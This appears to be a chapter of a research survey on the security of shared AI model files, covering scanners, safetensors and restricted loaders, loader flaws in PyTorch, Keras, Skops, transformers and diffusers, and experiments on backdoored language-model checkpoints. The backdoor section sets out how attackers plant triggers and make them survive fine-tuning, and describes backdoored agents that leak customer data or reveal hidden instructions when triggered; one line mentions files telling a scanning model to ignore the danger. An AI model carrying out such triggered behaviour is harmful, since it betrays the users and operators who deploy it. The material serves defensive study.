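DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model makes the final judgement. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised seven false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older model, it raised only three but missed 24 malicious files. Those 24 were obvious demonstrations, such as payloads that print a message, so the difference was in effect over whether a harmless test counts as malicious. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors.

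Qin and colleagues examined all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven, the language model had reasoned that the file was benign but then labelled it malicious. In the other 13, the trace did not contain enough information to determine whether the file was malicious. Newer models should contradict their own reasoning less often.

A language model also gives attackers a new target, because a malicious file can contain text telling the model to ignore the danger. DITTO detected the payload in the one such case Qin and colleagues describe, but they call their tests preliminary.

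A scanner that catches all 92 malicious files may still miss others. If it missed 3% of such files on average, it would catch all 92 about 6% of the time. The files are also not a random sample of what attackers will upload next.

### Files that get no verdict

Many published scores leave out the files that a scanner could not judge. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this omission can hide. The eBay researchers generated 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped variants of the same file into families. They labelled 70 families malicious and 65 benign, and left ten damaged ones unlabelled.

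| Scanner | Malicious families caught, of 70 | Benign families flagged, of 65 | Labelled families without a verdict, of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |

ModelScan correctly classified all 67 families for which it gave a verdict, so it scored 100% on the usual measures. But it gave no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious families and 20 of the 65 benign ones. If a hub allowed files without a verdict, those 48 malicious families would reach users, while blocking such files would also block the 20 benign families.

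Adding a second scanner helps only partly. ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48 malicious families that ModelScan gave no verdict on, but ModelAudit also flagged all 20 benign ones. Combining the three scanners, so that a file is flagged if any of them flags it, gave the same result as using ModelAudit alone.

ModelAudit's 60 false alarms come from a strict policy. It flags files that can run code, whether or not the code is malicious, and the benign families included many files with custom objects that need this ability. Lan and colleagues point out that such a warning may still be useful. Their files are also synthetic, so rates on a hub are likely to differ. ModelAudit flagged 36% of PickleBall's real benign files, compared with 92% of the benign files in this test.

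Missing verdicts are common on Hugging Face too. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, the 685 popular files without a valid result made up 7% of all the pickle-based files found. A hub could mark these files "not scanned", which would at least stop users from taking a missing warning as a good sign.

### How many alerts are real

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. The share of alerts that are real is:

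real share = (M × d) / (M × d + B × f)

Here *M* is the number of malicious models, *B* the number of benign ones, *d* the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and *f* its false alarm rate.

ModelShield's first scan of Hugging Face found 41 malicious models among 105,000. A scanner that caught all 41 and had DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7% would also flag about 735 of the 104,959 benign models, so only 41 of its 776 alerts, or about 5%, would be real. With PickleScan's false alarm rate of 25.1%, it would flag about 26,300 benign models, and under 0.2% of its alerts would be real.

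If only the two cases of real-world malware count, even the better scanner gives about one real alert in 390.

These rates come from pickle files, but hubs also hold formats such as safetensors and GGUF, which a pickle scanner is unlikely to flag. In the survey of popular repositories, 9.3% contained pickle-based files. If 10% of the 105,000 models contained such files, including all 41 malicious models, the better scanner would raise about 73 false alarms, and 36% of its alerts would be real. For PickleScan, 1.5% of alerts would be real, close to the 1.4% (eight of 565 alerts) that Ali and Case found when they ran four list-based scanners on real uploads.

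How much work false alarms create, and for whom, depends on who has to check them. The 105,000 models arrived over six weeks. If a trained reviewer needs five minutes per alert, 776 alerts take about 65 hours, or 11 hours a week, which a hub could easily handle. At PickleScan's rate, the work would take about 2,200 hours, or nine people working full time for those six weeks. Hugging Face instead shows the warnings to users, so thousands of developers may each have to investigate the same harmless file.

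A scanner run on all 105,000 models would need a false alarm rate of about 0.04%, or one benign model in 2,560, for half its alerts to be real. The benchmarks are too small to measure a rate that low. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, but a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of benign files would also raise none in a test of that size about 8% of the time.

### What scanners leave unexamined

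All of these tools look for code that acts on the computer. As Lan and colleagues note, such scans can't rule out a backdoor in the weights. The list-based scanners read a pickle file's instructions but skip the stored weights, and DITTO stops tracing once the model has loaded.

ModelShield does run the model, but on an input it generates, such as a random image or a string of words, which is very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. It also records only the system calls and doesn't check the model's output. If the housing company's fraud filter had a backdoor, it would make the same system calls as a clean filter while letting through the message with the misspelled street name.

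## Safer formats and restricted loading: design, flaws and uptake

A scanner has to determine whether the code in a model file is harmful. Developers can avoid the need for this by storing weights in a data-only format such as safetensors or by loading pickle files with a restricted loader.

### The safetensors format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers fill the rest of the file.

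Take a file with one tensor called "w", a 2 by 2 grid of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the tensor takes 16. The header reads:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

"F32" means 32-bit floating-point numbers. The two offsets mean that the tensor starts at byte 0 of the data section and ends just before byte 16. This text is 57 bytes long, and the library adds seven spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The whole file takes 88 bytes:

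| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8 to 71 | The header, with its seven spaces |
| 72 to 87 | The four numbers, row by row |

To load the tensor, a program reads the length, reads the header and copies 16 bytes into memory. It never imports or calls a function that the file's author chose. It also checks that the offsets span exactly the 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes that a 2 by 2 tensor of four-byte numbers needs. Tensors may not overlap or leave gaps, and the last one must end where the file ends, so an attacker can't append a program as Mir2k did with GGUF files.

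In 2023, Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face and two other AI organisations. The auditors found no way for a file to run code, but they found vague passages in the specification and missing checks that let a file be valid in both safetensors and another format. The developers fixed both problems. The audit covered the format and the library that reads it, not the models people store in safetensors files.

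Safetensors does not protect against backdoors, malicious chat templates or Python files elsewhere in the repository. Many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors one, which Kellas and colleagues describe as a continuing risk. Converting a pickle file can be dangerous too, because the converter normally has to load it first. HiddenLayer used this to show how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's conversion service.

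### Weights-only mode

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader, weights-only mode, in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. In this mode, PyTorch reads pickle files with its own restricted version of the pickle machine. When a file calls for a function or class, the loader checks the name against a short list of basic Python types and the PyTorch functions that rebuild tensors. If the name is not on the list, loading stops with an error before the function runs. This blocks harmless functions, such as Python's print, as well as calls to the operating system.

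PyTorch's weights-only mode restores only the weights, so the user still has to supply the architecture's code. Many genuine models contain objects from other libraries, which the mode rejects unless the user adds their names to the allowed list. Users have to decide for themselves which names are safe. Kellas and colleagues found that some library maintainers switch the mode off under pressure from users who want their models to load. The text-processing library flair does this inside its own loading function, so a developer who calls that function gets an unrestricted load, whatever PyTorch's default is.

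### PickleBall's lists for each library

PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate list of permitted classes and functions for each library by analysing the library's source code without running it. Suppose a library defines a class called Model, whose weights belong to a class called Tensor, and rebuilds each Tensor with a function that reads numbers from a file. PickleBall starts from Model, follows its attributes to Tensor, and adds both classes to the list. It then adds the functions the library needs to restore them, which here means only the file reader. When someone loads a model made with that library, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and permits only what is on the list.

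On the 336 test files described earlier, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones, or 79.8%. It increased loading time by about 2.6%. The best existing restricted loader loaded 22% fewer benign models.

Qin and colleagues note that 36 of the 51 benign models PickleBall rejected were YOLO models, which depend on getattr. PickleBall rejected only 15 of the other 201 benign models, or about 7%. Adding getattr to the allowlist would let the YOLO models load, but attackers could then use it too.

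The perfect score on malicious files warrants some caution because the test did not include an attacker who had studied PickleBall's lists to find permitted functions that do harm in combination. Kellas and colleagues accept that such an attack remains possible, though it is much harder than naming a function that runs commands.

### Two flaws in weights-only mode

A flaw that became public in April 2025 let a model file run an attacker's code in weights-only mode. Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, explains in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that the mode also accepted files in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that saves a model as a program. Zhou found weaknesses in the engine that runs TorchScript and used them to execute code, bypassing the list of permitted functions.

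The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in version 2.6.0, according to *CVE-2025-32434* in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Version 2.6 was also the first to use weights-only mode by default. Developers who had turned the mode on as a precaution in earlier versions were therefore still exposed.

Zhou found a second flaw, this time in the restricted loader itself, which Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* attributes it to poor checking of some pickle instructions and stored sizes. A file could declare one number of elements while its archive contained another, or apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to a different kind of object. Either could corrupt the program's memory and possibly let an attacker run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw by checking for these cases.

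The safetensors loader compares each tensor's shape with its offsets to catch mismatches. It has far fewer cases to check than a restricted pickle loader, because safetensors files contain no instructions. A restricted pickle loader has to interpret a small program and handle every permitted instruction correctly.

### Flaws in Keras and Skops

The Keras and Skops formats are both meant to store a complete model, including its architecture, without the dangers of pickle. Both describe the model in JSON. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for models made with scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Before a model is loaded, Skops lists any types that are not already marked as trusted, for the user to approve.

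Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both libraries and found six flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code:

| Library | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A model's settings could present any Python function as a layer, and Keras would import and call it | Version 3.9 imports only from a list of trusted modules |
| Keras | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off | Keras accepts only an approved kind of object and blocks several of its own functions |
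| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and Keras gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too |
| Skops | Skops checked an object's type, but not which of its attributes the file would reach | Version 0.12.0 checks the type against the real object and shows the attribute to the user |
| Skops | Skops checked a function's full name, but used only part of it to choose the function | Version 0.12.0 also requires the other part to be correct |
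| Skops | The tool for writing a model's description page could switch to a pickle-based loader without telling the user | Version 0.13.0 asks for explicit permission |

After the first attack, Keras restricted imports to its own modules. Digregorio and colleagues got around this fix with a second attack, using something dangerous they found inside those modules. PickleBall's lists do not prevent this kind of attack.

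Google's security team at first saw no need to fix the HDF5 flaw, and told the researchers it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed it. Google's team had a point, though, because the safety of a JSON model description depends on every check the library makes while loading it, and Safetensors is safer because it describes much less.

Users also take time to install the fixes. After Keras 3.9 came out, several versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

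### What Hugging Face's scanners made of the flaws

Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six attack files, undisguised, to Hugging Face with the company's permission. The hub labelled three of them "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a label, because one scan stayed in the queue even after a second upload.

Both files marked "Safe" were Skops models. None of the hub's scanners supported the format, but their results did not make this clear. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model". The hub combined these results into a "Safe" label, which was worse for users than no label.

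PickleScan relied on the file's extension. It passed a malicious pickle file with a .skops extension as "not a pickle", then flagged the same file when the researchers changed the extension to .pkl. Only Protect AI labelled the first Keras attack "Unsafe", and it had added its rule for such attacks after the flaw became public. The hub also marked Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer as "Unsafe".

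Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel running short loading scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. Turning on PyTorch's weights-only mode raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0.

The respondents were recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures mean little. But the option with "safe" in its name had the larger rise, even though PyTorch's mode enforces a stricter limit. Having to supply the architecture separately may also have made PyTorch's option look riskier.

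### The 2026 flaws in transformers

In 2026, researchers found several ways around the remote code flag in Hugging Face's own libraries.

The most serious flaw in the transformers library involved kernels, small pieces of optimised code that speed up part of a model. Transformers can download kernels from the hub as Python packages. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that the library copied every field in a model's settings file into its own internal settings, including a private field that selected the kernel. An attacker could set that field to the name of a malicious repository. Anyone who loaded the model then ran the attacker's code, even with the remote code flag off and all the weights in safetensors.

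Hugging Face fixed this by changing Transformers to ignore the private field when it reads a settings file and to require the remote code flag for any kernel from outside an official account. Pluto notes that the library still accepts other unexpected fields. Pluto would prefer a list of permitted ones.

The attack also required an optional package called kernels. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The smaller number is probably a much better guide to how many installations were exposed, although downloads don't correspond one-to-one with machines, and Pluto argues that kernels is most common on the servers most worth attacking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, whereas Pluto traces the flaw to a change in 4.56.0. Pluto's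 account is more specific and easier to check.

Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto's report. But the release notes mentioned it in one line among routine repairs, and the official record of the flaw appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Companies that rely on security advisories to decide what to update had none to act on for most of that time.

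Another flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), transformers took the remote code flag for a component inside the model from the model's own settings file. An attacker could therefore use that file to allow remote code even when the user had disallowed it.

A third flaw, less harmful by itself, is that some versions of transformers saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, and left it there if the user refused. The file did not run at that point, but CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) warns that a later, trusted load could use it where several loads share a cache. Hugging Face had not issued a patch when CERT/CC published the note on 1 September.

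### The 2026 flaws in diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced a group of flaws in it to one mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading the model, but loaded the code later without repeating the check. An attacker only had to make the loading step find code that the check had not found.

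Researchers found one way around the check, which relied on a difference in how the download and loading steps handled file names. When the user had not asked for any custom code, the loading step still looked for a file with a certain odd name, which the check ignored. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827* lists version 0.37.0 as affected. Another researcher reported related cases. In one, the user took the weights from one repository and the code from another, and the library checked only the weights repository. In another, the user loaded a copy already on disk, so the library skipped the download step, which included the check.

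The remaining flaw was that Diffusers fetched and checked the settings file first, then fetched everything else in a separate request. If the repository's owner changed the settings between the two requests, Diffusers did not check the new version. In tests, the gap was about 0.3 seconds.

An attacker could not time this for a chosen victim, but with a popular model could catch people by chance. If 4,000 people an hour download a model for the first time, an average of 4,000 / 3,600 × 0.3, or about 0.33, are in the 0.3-second gap at any moment, so the attacker would catch roughly one person for every three changes. Anyone who started a download after the change would see the usual request for permission, so the attacker would have to reverse the change quickly to avoid notice.

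Diffusers 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released at the end of April, moved the check to the step that loads the code, so every route to running custom code now passes through the check. Zaban and Shani reported a similar gap in transformers, where a user could approve one version of a repository's code and run a newer one. Transformers prints a warning but still runs the code. Users can close the gap by pinning a version, so that every request fetches the same files.

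In STPA terms, the diffusers check was a controller with an out-of-date process model, because its result was correct only for the repository as it had been a moment earlier.

Neither Pluto nor Zaban and Shani report an attack that used these flaws. Pluto recommends loading models in an isolated process with no passwords or outbound network access, which limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. A security executive quoted in Mascellino (2026), *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, recommends similar measures.

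### How many popular models still use pickle

Two surveys of Hugging Face differ widely on how common pickle is. Kellas and colleagues also report how many pickle models weights-only mode can load.

| Source | Repositories covered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 of any age, with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 | Those with at least one pickle file | 44.9% |
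| Kellas and colleagues | 1,426 popular ones that offered only pickle files | Those with a file that weights-only mode would reject | 15.4% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026, with more than 1,000 downloads a month | Those with a pickle-based file | 9.3% |

The first survey found pickle files in 45% of repositories, including models that people uploaded years ago and still download. The last survey, about a year later, found them in 9% but covered only new models, so the difference doesn't measure the change in pickle's overall share. If every repository from the first survey had stayed popular and unchanged, and the new ones had joined them, about 8,400 of 26,700 repositories, or 32%, would contain pickle files. The real figure will differ because some old models have lost their users, but the overall share changes slowly even when most new models avoid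 pickle.

The researchers also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, while Qin and colleagues checked the extensions against the hub's scan results and their own tests, and excluded 580 files that did not need pickle. This probably explains only a small part of the difference.

People who use a repository containing a pickle file do not necessarily load that file, because the transformers library normally loads the safetensors version when both are present. In the first survey, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with just over 400 million for those with only pickle. The pickle-only repositories are more worrying, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

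Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, managed to analyse 1,426, and compared the functions and classes in each file with PyTorch's default list of allowed ones. They found 219 repositories, 15.4% of those analysed, with at least one file that PyTorch would block. If the same share held for all 4,553, about 700 repositories would be affected, or 4% of all those in the survey. The 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the rejections, and many of them came from major libraries such as NumPy. PyTorch could therefore make many of these models loadable by reviewing a fairly short list of names.

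### Repositories that need their own code

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted the models that need custom Python code on five platforms:

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
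| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The total is 46,097, which Siddiq and colleagues describe as around 45,000. Some are probably copies of each other. OpenCSG added 3,863 repositories with custom code in August 2024, after it introduced a feature for importing models from other platforms.

On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Almost two thirds of the hub's custom-code models generate text, so developers who work with new language models will encounter the remote code flag more often than they would expect from the 1.74% figure.

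Siddiq and colleagues then ran several code-checking tools on the Python files that could run during loading. One tool, Bandit, raised warnings for 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of those warnings were about assert, a statement programmers use to test their assumptions. Another, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe ways of loading data, including pickle. A search for malware signatures matched 7% of the repositories, but more than four fifths of the matches were to the signature of a harmless 3D graphics format.

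These results are evidence of careless programming, but they don't show how many of the repositories are malicious. Siddiq and colleagues also ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two other model scanners on the same repositories. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, which is unsurprising because these tools mainly examine model files.

The platforms do little to fill this gap. As of October 2025, none of the five ran custom code in isolation, and only Hugging Face documented any automatic scanning. PyTorch Hub prompts users to confirm that they trust a repository. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before accepting it, which is feasible with 16 repositories but would be impossible with two million.

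### Why developers switch safeguards off

Siddiq and colleagues studied what developers think of the remote code flag by searching GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for its name and the name of PyTorch's equivalent. They kept 612 discussions, most of them bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub. The sample leans towards complaints because people who had no trouble with the flag had little reason to write about it.

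Much of the discussion is about getting a model to work. Some developers turn the flag on because a model needs its own code, then find that another tool doesn't pass the setting along. Others find that their company's hosting service forbids remote code, or that the model's code no longer works with the current version of transformers. These developers treat the flag as another setting needed to load the model, and few of their posts would prompt anyone to read the code.

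Some developers wrongly think that the flag only lets the library read a model's description, or that pinning a version has the same effect as setting the flag. Pinning helps by preventing the code from changing later, but the pinned version may already be malicious.

Other developers refuse to use the flag because of company policy or a public leaderboard's ban. Some of them copy the model's Python files into their own project or alter the library to skip the check, so the same code still runs. Copying gives them a version that does not change and that they could read, but they will not receive the model author's later fixes.

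Many ask for the model's code to be added to the official library, which would make the flag unnecessary. The library's developers would then have to review the code and maintain it for years, and users would have to wait to use new models, as GGUF users already do.

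## Experiments on backdoored checkpoints passed to fine-tuners

Safer formats and loaders do not protect against backdoored weights. No one has publicly identified such weights in a hostile upload, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor and then fine-tune the model as an unsuspecting user would.

### How an attacker trains a backdoor into weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example in which a small language model learns to name capital cities correctly, whatever answer the user suggests. Asked "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", it replies "Lima". The attacker then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model agrees with "Quito" when the phrase is present and otherwise still answers "Lima". A working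 backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. For one example, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. An attacker lowers two losses at once, an objective that *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) sets out in this form:

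attacker's loss = *N(θ)* + *λ* × *T(θ)*

Here *θ* is the set of weights, *N(θ)* is the average loss on normal examples with correct answers, *T(θ)* is the average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's answers, and *λ* sets how much *T* counts. For the housing company's fraud filter, *N* would cover ordinary messages with the right labels, and *T* would cover fraudulent messages that contain the misspelled street name and are labeled "harmless". An attacker who lowered only *T* might get a filter that lets everything through, which someone would soon notice.

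The clean examples also help the model learn the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to produce a backdoor alone, yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature calls for the attacker's answer. The clean examples show that it is the trigger, because they share every other feature but have normal answers.

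An attacker may need very few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a customer-service agent on about 4,000 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. The trigger's wording also mattered. When 5% of a web-browsing agent's training data was poisoned, a passage of ordinary English worked as a trigger 98% of the time, but a string of random-looking identifiers worked only 8% of the time. Triggers that look normal may therefore be easier to plant.

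*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), as the trigger instead of specific words. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) traces the threat to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that an attacker could distribute a backdoored image classifier and trigger it later. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig studied pretrained language models and looked for ways to make a backdoor resist the user's fine-tuning.

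### Why clean fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

When the housing company fine-tunes the filter on its own messages, it lowers a different loss, *F(θ)*, the average over those messages. If none of them contains the misspelled street name, *F(θ)* does not include *T(θ)*. Letting the trigger through then doesn't raise the loss, so the backdoor can weaken only as a side effect of other changes.

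For one small training step, the side effect is roughly:

*T* after the step ≈ *T* before the step − *η* × (*f* · *t*)

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The gradients *f* and *t* are the directions in which *F* and *T* rise fastest. The fine-tuner's step strengthens the backdoor when *f* · *t* is positive, meaning the two gradients point in similar directions, and weakens it when *f* · *t* is negative. If the attacker has trained the backdoor well, *T* is already near its minimum and *t* is close to zero, so a small step has almost no effect on the backdoor, though many steps can still move the weights far enough to destroy it.

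*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) compared clean training with training that includes the trigger. The study covered six models with up to 8 billion weights, each carrying up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. One made the model continue in French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". Twenty training steps on ordinary web text, about 84 million tokens, left the attack success rates unchanged. When the researchers inserted one trigger into 1% of the texts and kept the normal continuation after it, the same number of steps suppressed that backdoor.

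Suppressing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the one for French. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant known backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, with success rates near 100%, so an attacker could choose a type this defence handles badly.

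### Backdoored models after clean fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, using two sets of agent tasks. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and WebArena asks agents to carry out tasks on websites. On τ-Bench, the trigger was a bland privacy notice inside a customer's record, which made the agent send the customer's details to an outside server. On WebArena, a hidden passage about web accessibility made the agent send out the user's goal. In both cases, the agent could still finish the user's task.

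The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data, as a downstream user would. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 70 were airline tasks and the rest general tool use, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. For WebArena, they used the agent's original training data with every poisoned example removed, which is about the best clean data a user could hope for, and the rate stayed at 100%. Performance on the real tasks improved at first, so the fine-tuning would have looked successful to a user.

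Clean training on τ-Bench used a fairly low learning rate, one tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The WebArena result is stronger evidence because its learning rates for planting and clean training were about the same.

The smaller τ-Bench model also behaved oddly. Before clean training, its backdoor worked in only 55% of airline tasks, so a rate above 90% afterward would be an increase. Clean training may have taught the agent to look up customer records more reliably, so that it encountered the trigger more often, but Boisvert and colleagues do not test this.

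Clean training did more damage to a length-triggered backdoor. Wen and colleagues trained a model, apparently Gemma-3-4B, to reveal its developer's hidden instructions whenever the input reached about 64 tokens. They planted the behaviour with programming data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news items by topic. This fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate on inputs slightly over the threshold from 100% to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.6%, compared with 91.7% for a model fine-tuned from a clean checkpoint.

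News items can easily exceed 64 tokens, so the clean data here probably did contain the trigger, paired with normal answers, which would help explain the drop. In another test by Wen and colleagues, adding 100 normal examples that met the length condition cut the success rate of an exact-length trigger from 97% to 78%. The success rate of a trigger that covered every length above a threshold fell only from 99% to 95%.

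*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary triggers with ones designed to survive fine-tuning. The backdoor made a film-review classifier answer "sorry, I cannot answer that". The ordinary trigger was a few rare words. The researchers chose the durable one so that learning the clean task would also reinforce the backdoor, which means a large *f* · *t* in the formula above. They fine-tuned the models first on clean reviews, then on programming and maths problems mixed with some clean reviews.

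| Experiment | Model | Trigger | Clean data | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion weights | Privacy notice in a customer's record | 1,000 to 5,000 examples of tool use | Above 90% |
| The same, WebArena | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 7 and 8 billion weights | Hidden passage about accessibility | Original training data without the poisoned examples | 100% |
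| Wen and colleagues | Probably Gemma-3-4B | Input of about 64 tokens or more | News items to sort by topic | About 40% |
| Cui and colleagues, ordinary trigger | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | Rare words | Film reviews, then programming and maths | Below 30% |
| The same, designed to last | The same | Words chosen to fit the clean task | The same | 99 to 100% |

In the smallest model, the similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for the rare words and 0.60 for the chosen words, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the success rate of the rare-word backdoor had fallen from 100% to 70%, while that of the chosen-word backdoor was still 100%. The one-step formula correctly predicts which backdoor would survive better, but it doesn't predict the fall, since even a similarity of 0.20 should have strengthened the backdoor slightly.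 The formula covers a single small step, and a whole training run can move the weights far from where the researchers measured the gradients.

An attacker can also hide the backdoor where fine-tuning has little effect. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) did this for models that control robots using camera images and spoken or written instructions. The researchers identified the parts of the model that change least during fine-tuning and trained the backdoor only into those. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two simulators and 79.8% in real-world tasks, compared with 31.7% to 39.4% for an earlier method.

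### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Fine-tuning on clean data for the same task can be the best remedy for simple backdoors. Clean film reviews cut the rare-word backdoor in the Llama model from 87% to 4%. But the WebArena agents, whose backdoor came from data in which a quarter of the examples were poisoned, kept it after training on a clean version of the same data. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls the poisoned share, and can make the backdoor as strong as the model's ordinary performance allows.

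Fine-tuning on a different task can weaken a backdoor by making the model forget the skill the attacker tied it to. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming and maths without any film reviews. The success rate of their durable backdoor fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews dropped to 81%. When they mixed in clean reviews, a common way to prevent forgetting, accuracy recovered to 88% and the backdoor's success rate returned to 100%. Fine-tuners who try to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore also keep its backdoor.

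The amount of clean data seems to matter less than its content. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples did not remove the backdoor from the τ-Bench agents, and 84 million tokens of web text had no effect on the backdoor in the experiments by Bouger and colleagues. A few normal examples containing the trigger would have weakened it more, but a user who does not know the trigger can include it only by luck.

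Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Over three passes through 200 trigger-free shopping tasks, the agent's task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the customer's task, so an agent could leak data and still earn it.

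Many users train only a small part of the model, to save memory. The most popular method is LoRA, which leaves each grid of downloaded weights *W* unchanged and learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, a common setting, *B* and *A* together hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *W* still contains all the attacker's numbers. *B* and *A* could in principle cancel their effect, but clean data doesn't train them to do so. When Boisvert and colleagues used LoRA to train a backdoored 7-billion-weight agent on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the attack success rate afterwards was 100%.

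Freezing part of the model had a similar result in tests by Cui and colleagues. Their durable backdoor kept its 100% success rate, and the model reached 95% accuracy on film reviews but solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with 45.8% after a full update.

### Shared adapters and merged models

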